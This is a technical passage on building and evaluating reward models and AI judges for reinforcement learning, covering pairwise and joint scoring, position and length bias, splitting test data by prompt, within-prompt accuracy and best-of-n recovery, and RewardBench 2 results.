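*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), which picks one response from the group at random and compares the others with it. A response earns 1 if it beats this reference and −1 otherwise. Averaged over all possible references, a response's reward is its wins minus its losses, divided by n − 1, where n is the group size. BRPO therefore gives the same reward on average as comparing every pair, but with more noise, and a single reference can't separate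 two responses that both beat it.

When the reference is very good or very bad, nearly every response gets the same reward. BRPO drops a prompt when the rewards are too lopsided, which for 16 responses means a split of 13 to 3 or worse. If the judge ranked all 16 consistently, around 40% of random references would cause the prompt to be dropped, so some of the computation saved goes to responses that training never uses.

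Jia and colleagues trained one writing model with BRPO and another with an ordinary scorer and GRPO. In a human evaluation of 166 cases, the BRPO model won 28, lost 18 and tied 120, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that a model trained from scratch with the ordinary scorer produced some gibberish, while the BRPO version did not. However, the two setups differed in both the judge and the algorithm. Song and colleagues note that no one has measured what BRPO loses compared with judging every pair.

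**Fixed references.** Wang, Zhu and colleagues also count wins against reference responses from a model that doesn't change during training, so a response's score doesn't depend on the rest of its group. For a group of n responses, this takes fewer comparisons than comparing every pair only if there are fewer than (n − 1)/2 references. With eight references, the group must have at least 18 responses.

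The two studies disagree about whether references should stay fixed. Jia and colleagues found that a good response from an earlier round soon became too easy to beat. If every response beats every reference, all the rewards are equal, so GRPO has no training signal. Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that a fixed set of references is more stable, and in their experiments it did about as well as comparisons within the group or slightly better.

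With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.8% using probabilities, 38.7% using wins within the group and 39.4% using fixed references. The paper's headline figure of 41.3% was obtained by also taking eight votes on every comparison. The probability method uses only one judgement per response, so the gains may come partly from making more judgements.

If the judge is consistent, win counts space responses evenly, like the listwise targets in LiRE, however much the responses differ in quality. Wang, Zhu and colleagues say that win counts reflect the size of these differences, but this is true only to the extent that the judge is inconsistent on close pairs.

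### When verdicts form a cycle

A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each response then has one win, so counting wins cannot rank them. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such cycles occur when a judge compares every pair among four responses. They appeared in 5.0% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 62.5% of the time. Larger groups have more chances for a cycle, since four responses contain four sets of three and eight responses contain 56.

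Liu, Zhang and colleagues treat cycles as random errors and remove the verdicts that cause them. Their program looks for an order of the responses that contradicts as few verdicts as possible. It moves to the front any response that no remaining response beats, and to the back any response that beats no remaining response. If neither kind exists, it takes the response with the most wins minus losses. It then deletes every verdict that contradicts the order and scores each response by its remaining wins minus losses.

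In their example, the verdicts among five responses all fit the order A, B, C, D, E, except that E beats B:

| Response | Wins minus losses, all verdicts | After deleting E's win over B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −2 | −2 |
| E | −2 | −3 |

The deletion breaks both ties, but the greedy procedure can miss it. After it places A, responses B and C are tied, and if it takes C next, it deletes two verdicts instead of one. Five responses have only 120 possible orders and eight have 40,320, so a program could check them all.

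Deleting any one of the three verdicts in an isolated cycle of three removes the cycle, so even a better search would pick the winner arbitrarily. Counting wins gives all three equal scores, which seems more honest. Wang, Zhu and colleagues have the judge vote several times on each pair and give priority to the most lopsided results. If the votes are 7–1, 6–2 and 5–3, the 5–3 verdict is the natural one to drop.

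Removing cycles had a modest effect on training. Qwen3-14B scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard with the cleaned verdicts, 52.0 with Elo ratings and 51.6 with win rates, each give or take about 1. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 52.5, 50.9 and 51.9. Cycles may result from something other than random error, such as judging by accuracy in one comparison and style in the next. In that case, deleting a verdict would discard a real preference.

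### The order in which a judge reads responses

A judge that reads two responses may favour one position. Jia and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,000 pairs of responses, each in both orders, and it scored the first response higher around 60% of the time. An unbiased judge would do so half the time. Their own judge at first favoured the second response.

The order in which a judge sees two responses can distort rewards as well as add noise. Suppose a program always lists a new response before the reference, and the judge picks the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time. A response exactly as good as the reference then earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average instead of 0. Taking more votes in the same order doesn't help, because each vote has the same bias. Judging every pair in both orders helps, but it doubles the number of judgements, to 56 for eight responses.

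Jia and colleagues reduced position bias during training. They first fine-tuned their judge on Claude's critiques of 500 pairs, all of which Claude had judged correctly in both orders. They then trained the judge on pairs in both orders and gave less weight to correct verdicts for whichever position it currently favoured. If it picked the first response in 60 of 100 cases, correct verdicts for the first response had a weight of 0.8 and those for the second had a weight of 1.2. The share of picks for each position settled near 50%.

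### Scoring a whole group together

A judge that reads the whole list at once makes only one judgement and can apply one standard to every response. But trying every order to cancel position effects is impractical for a group of eight, because there are far too many orders.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectOmni*, used joint scoring to train a model that answers questions about people's emotions in videos. When their judge scored each answer alone, over 73% of the scores were between 9 and 10, so GRPO had little difference between answers to learn from. They then showed the judge all four answers to a question and had it compare them before scoring each from 1 to 10. With both sets of scores on a common scale, the standard deviation within a group rose from 4.9% to 13.8% of the mean.

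A wider spread of scores isn't necessarily more accurate, because the instructions asked for scores that differed and a judge could comply by exaggerating trivial differences. If GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it removes most of the benefit of a wider spread.

The paper reports that joint scoring raised the trained model's accuracy on its main benchmark from 69.78% to 71.89%. However, the same two figures appear in another comparison, between a model trained with only one of two special rewards (69.78%) and a model trained with both (71.89%). The second reward may therefore explain some or all of the gain.

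The comparison by Liu, Zhang and colleagues is less favourable to joint scoring. Qwen3-14B scored 49.4 on Arena-Hard with listwise rewards and 51.6 with win rates from pairs, while Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 and 51.9 respectively. This fits what Kim and colleagues found earlier, that an AI judge ordered texts better when given two at a time than when given five. Jia and colleagues also gave their judge only two responses because they found that extra ones interfered with its judgements.

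For reinforcement learning with large groups, a judge that scores one response at a time is the best starting point, since the computation grows only in proportion to group size and the scores don't depend on the order of the responses or on which others are in the group. Comparing every pair is practical for groups of about four. With four responses, it takes six judgements, or 12 if each pair is judged in both orders. Joint scoring is worth trying when separate scores bunch together, if the program shuffles the responses and uses the scores only within that group.

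## Checking the scorer and finding grouping faults

### Splitting the data by prompt

Before computing any accuracy, the developer has to separate the test data from the training data. The safe way is to split the data by prompt, keeping all of a prompt's responses and pairs on the same side of the split.

Splitting by pair instead leaks test answers into the training data. Suppose a labeller ranked nine responses to one prompt, and a random 20% of the 36 pairs go in the test set. Each response in a test pair also belongs to seven other pairs, so it is almost certain to appear in the training data. Often the training data also implies the test label. If it contains both "A beats C" and "C beats B", a scorer that has learned those two pairs already puts A above B. If the labeller's ranking is consistent, about 68% of test pairs can be inferred from two training pairs in this way. A scorer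 that only memorised its training responses would get all of those test pairs right but do no better than chance on a new prompt.

The split matters even when each row holds a single pair, because prompts can repeat. *SESSE* (2026), which tests a method for AI judges, randomly divides the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench into 1,985 for development and 1,000 for testing. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) removed repeated prompts from the same benchmark, which left 2,733. About 11% of the pairs in a random 1,000-pair test set would therefore share a prompt with the development set. The harm to *SESSE*'s results is probably small, since its method uses the development pairs to collect a judge's errors and choose a setting.

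Exact matching misses some repeated prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found 511 distinct opening messages among the 519 prompts in HelpSteer2's validation set when comparing the text exactly, and 509 when ignoring capitalization and spacing. Finding paraphrases requires a similarity search. All turns of a conversation should go on the same side of the split.

Reading fifty or so test pairs also helps check whether the two texts in each pair belong together. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) made preference pairs from a dataset of moral judgements by joining neighbouring rows with opposite labels. In the part about everyday morality, about half of the pairs joined unrelated texts. Five well-regarded reward models got 48–72% of those pairs right. On correctly matched pairs, their accuracy was 39–89% with the original prompt and 96–100% with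 a prompt that stated what to judge. The poor results came from how the researchers had built the test, and the prompt's wording lowered accuracy at least as much as the pairing did.

### Within-prompt accuracy

For each test prompt, the developer calculates the share of pairs that the scorer orders correctly, then averages these shares over the prompts. The developer leaves out pairs that the judges called ties and counts a pair as half right if the scorer gives both items equal scores.

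Averaging accuracy by prompt matters when group sizes vary. Suppose 100 prompts have nine responses each and 900 have two, and the scorer orders 80% of the pairs correctly in the large groups and 60% in the small ones. The large groups contain 3,600 of the 4,500 pairs, so accuracy over all same-prompt pairs is 76%. The average over prompts is 62%, which is the accuracy the developer should expect on a new prompt from the same mix.

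The margin of error should also be calculated by prompt. A program can draw whole prompts at random with replacement, recompute the average, and repeat this 1,000 times. With the correlation of 0.2 used in "How many responses to collect per prompt, and which to pair", 36 pairs from one prompt carry as much information as 4.5 independent pairs, so treating all 36 as independent would make the margin of error nearly three times too small.

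A more serious mistake is to include pairs of responses to different prompts. In this example, people rated two responses to each of two prompts:

| Response | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, better | 4 | 7 |
| A, worse | 3 | 8 |
| B, better | 2 | 3 |
| B, worse | 1 | 4 |

The scorer orders all four cross-prompt pairs correctly and both same-prompt pairs wrongly. Its accuracy over all six pairs is 67%, and the correlation between its scores and the ratings is 0.76, but best-of-n selection would choose the worse response for both prompts.

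Larger test sets make this worse. With 1,000 prompts and four responses to each, fewer than one pair in a thousand is a same-prompt pair, so accuracy over all pairs almost entirely measures how the scorer compares responses to different prompts. That matters for pooled selection (see "What scores mean between prompts") but not for choosing among responses to one prompt.

### When good agreement leads to poor choices

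The same problem occurs with real scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots, with four responses to each prompt from Llama models. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100, and each response also had a reference score that was treated as its true quality. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47, which many developers would accept, but it fell to 0.27 when each prompt's mean was subtracted from both sets.

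Landesberg measures the value of the judge's choices by recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best choice − quality of a random choice),

with each quality averaged over the prompts. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, and it chose the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Most of the overall agreement was about prompts, because differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores.

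GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. Ordinary reward models seldom give exact ties, so a reward model with the same overall correlation might choose better than GPT-5 did. Asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs. But with four responses and the same computing budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately.

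Two further results show that the overall correlation can mislead. Landesberg rescaled five judges' scores with order-preserving functions, which raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but hardly changed recovery. Adding a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the original four responses. A test set should therefore contain responses about as similar as the ones the scorer will have to choose between. The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, so the exact percentages matter less than the differences between results.

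Even within-prompt accuracy can mispredict how well a scorer does at best-of-n selection. In Landesberg's example, four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A scorer that swaps the top two and ranks the rest correctly has 83% accuracy, but it chooses the 0.70 response, when a random choice would average 0.74. Its recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that it achieves, is −27%. A scorer that puts the best response first and reverses the other three has only 50% accuracy but 100% recovery.

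The direct test is to take a few hundred new prompts, sample n responses to each from the model that will be used, have people rate the responses, and calculate recovery. If rating every response costs too much, judges can compare the scorer's choice with a random one, which shows whether the scorer helps but not how much better it could do.

### How many responses each test prompt needs

Pair accuracy predicts later performance to some extent. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B on data with different shares of flipped labels. They used each model in turn as the gold scorer and treated the other nine as imperfect copies. For each copy, they measured how much of the improvement from using the gold scorer remained when the copy replaced it. Across the copies, the rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the share of improvement that remained was 0.75 for best-of-n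 selection and 0.61 for PPO. Copies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results.

The prediction improved slightly with more responses per prompt. Going from two responses to five raised the rank correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. With the total number of responses fixed, using more responses per prompt was generally better than using more prompts, though less so as the test set grew. One reason is that larger groups contain more pairs per response.

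Labels cost money, so Wen and colleagues also fixed the number of comparisons. A noisy simulated Bradley–Terry judge sorted each group by comparing two responses at a time. Larger groups still predicted best-of-n results better, but when few comparisons were allowed, the benefit soon shrank as groups grew. Larger groups had no clear advantage for PPO. Four or five responses per test prompt therefore seems a sensible size for a scorer used for best-of-n selection, while two may be enough for PPO. This recommendation is tentative because the experiments are from 2024 and had no human labels.

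The choice of responses in a test pair also mattered. The most predictive pairs for best-of-n compared a middling response with a worse one. For PPO, they compared a top response with a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the language model further towards high scores. Drawing the responses from the model that would later use the scorer didn't consistently help. Matching the subject of the test pairs to the task did help for best-of-n. Accuracy on mathematics had a rank correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, compared with 0.24 for accuracy on code.

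### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* groups responses in a way that is closer to best-of-n selection than pairs are. In five of its six domains, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, and the scorer gets credit only if the correct response has the highest score. Random guessing gets 25%. The table includes the results of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-scoring model in the paper:

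| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected responses | Skywork's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, often subtle | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Breaking a rule such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | A wrong answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Complying with a request they should refuse | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Answering a slightly different question | 98.4 |
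| Ties | 102 | A wrong answer to a question with several right ones | 81.2 |

In the benchmark's groups for precise instruction following, all four responses to a prompt come from the same language model, so that a scorer can't find the right one by recognising the output of a model that writes better.

The ties domain has questions like "Name a color of the rainbow", which have many correct answers. One part of its score measures whether every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. The other measures whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. Suppose "red" scores 5.0, "green" 4.6, "blue" 4.1 and a wrong answer 3.5. The order is correct, but the gap of 0.6 between "blue" and the wrong answer is smaller than the 0.9 between "red" and "blue". In reinforcement learning with this scorer, replacing "blue" with "red" would raise the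 reward more than replacing the wrong answer with "blue".

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, which was 84.1 for the Skywork model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model still led the public leaderboard, about five points ahead of fifth place. The general-purpose judges in the original table, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5, date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

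Averages are comparable only if they cover the same domains. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the ties domain because its test requires choosing one best response. This reduces the set from 1,865 prompts to 1,763. Recalculating the averages in the original table without ties moves another Skywork model, based on Qwen3 8B, from sixth place to third.

The benchmark predicts best-of-n selection well. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark average had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of choosing among 16 responses on seven other tests. A fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote the responses, because stronger models got so many answers right that the choice mattered less. The correlation could be lower when a strong model writes the responses.

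For PPO, the benchmark was a poor guide. The table gives three of the 17 reward models that the developers used to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which scored 54.1 before training:

| Model the scorer started from | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, with a higher learning rate and three epochs | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

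The scorer with the best benchmark result was also the best at choosing responses, but using it for PPO produced almost no improvement. The developers attribute this mainly to starting the scorer from a different model than the one PPO was training. For PPO, they recommend copying a good scorer's training recipe rather than downloading the scorer itself, though downloading it is reasonable for best-of-n selection.

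### Scores that follow length or style

The basic test for length bias is to score several responses to each prompt and correlate length with score within each prompt. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this with eight responses per prompt for reward models trained on three datasets, and found average correlations of 0.55 to 0.72. In the training data, the longer response was preferred in 56–63% of pairs, so the reward models had learned a much stronger preference for length than the labels contained.

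Balancing the data by length does not reliably fix the problem. On one dataset it lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62, and accuracy fell from 80% to 73%. Using responses from other prompts as negatives lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets, with no loss of accuracy. This supports the argument for such negatives in "Comparing responses to the same prompt or to different prompts".

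Recent reward models depend on length much less, and some are now biased against it. Fein and colleagues tested five of them on school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer of about 170 words, a padded version of about 480 words, and an incorrect answer of about 180 words. An unbiased scorer would rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often at either length. An older model based on DeBERTa was at chance with the short correct answer but did well with the padded one. Several newer models ranked the incorrect answer first more often when the correct one was padded, probably because their developers had filtered the data to remove a preference for length.

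A correlation between score and length pooled over prompts can miss a length bias. Fein and colleagues class the Skywork model based on Llama among those that penalise length too heavily, yet its scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.27 with length, which suggests a mild preference for long responses. When the five models scored 64 responses to each of 512 prompts, their within-prompt correlations averaged about 0.10 in absolute value. Some correlation is legitimate because a longer answer may be more complete, so the test with padded answers is better evidence of bias.

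Fein and colleagues also reduced the bias without retraining. They subtracted a scorer's average internal activations on short answers from its average on padded ones, then removed the direction of that difference from the activations before the last layer. The average size of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Style has similar effects. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the five models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. Scores also correlated with how typical a response was of one language model's writing relative to a panel of other models. The correlations averaged around 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. They were calculated on responses pooled across many prompts, so some of the effect could reflect differences between the prompts. *RewardBench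 2* compared scores within prompts and found the same tendency. Reward models ranked their own base model's writing slightly higher than other reward models did.

Bias results should be broken down by kind of prompt, because opposite biases can cancel. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that leading reward models avoided stereotypes about race and religion but preferred stereotypes about gender and profession, so the overall bias was near zero. A scorer could likewise favour long answers to coding questions and short ones in casual chat.

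### Symptoms and tests

The table lists faults that a developer may notice during or after training. Each symptom can have other causes, so the developer should test for the fault before trying to repair it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss rises within the first epoch | Shuffled pairs repeat the same responses (see "Putting comparisons into training batches") | Count the updates that use each response, then retrain with all of a prompt's pairs in one batch |
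| Scores follow length or style | Preferred responses are longer, or mostly come from one model | Correlate score with length within each prompt, and score correct answers in padded and hedged versions |
| Score gaps keep growing | The loss treats every label as certain | Plot the average gap, accuracy and loss on test prompts after each part of training |
| Prompts with many responses dominate | The loss gives every pair equal weight | Add up each prompt's share of the weight, and compare accuracy on large and small groups |
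| Accuracy is good but best-of-n selection is poor | The test pairs are too easy, or many compare different prompts | Calculate within-prompt accuracy on similar responses, then recovery |
| A threshold fails on new prompts | The scores include prompt offsets | Measure the share of responses that pass on each new set of prompts, and have people rate some near the threshold |

Growing gaps are often harmless for best-of-n selection. Wen and colleagues found that a standard measure of miscalibrated probabilities had almost no relation to later results, with rank correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. If the gaps have to give correct probabilities, the developer can multiply all the scores by one positive constant, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out prompts, without changing their order. For example, if judges agree with the scorer on 80% of pairs with a gap of 3, the gap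 should be 1.39, so the constant is about 0.46. If no single constant works for both small and large gaps, or for different kinds of prompt, the problem is in the labels or the model, and rescaling won't fix it.

In the earlier example with groups of nine and two, equal weight per pair would give 80% of the weight to the tenth of prompts with groups of nine. If accuracy is much higher on new prompts that resemble those than on other new prompts, the developer should retrain with equal weight per prompt and see whether the difference shrinks.

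A threshold may be more stable if the developer sets it by response quality rather than by the share of responses to keep. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted thresholds to limit the proportion of accepted responses rated below 2 out of 4. When they applied these thresholds to other data, the proportion stayed within five percentage points of its original value for four of six reward models.
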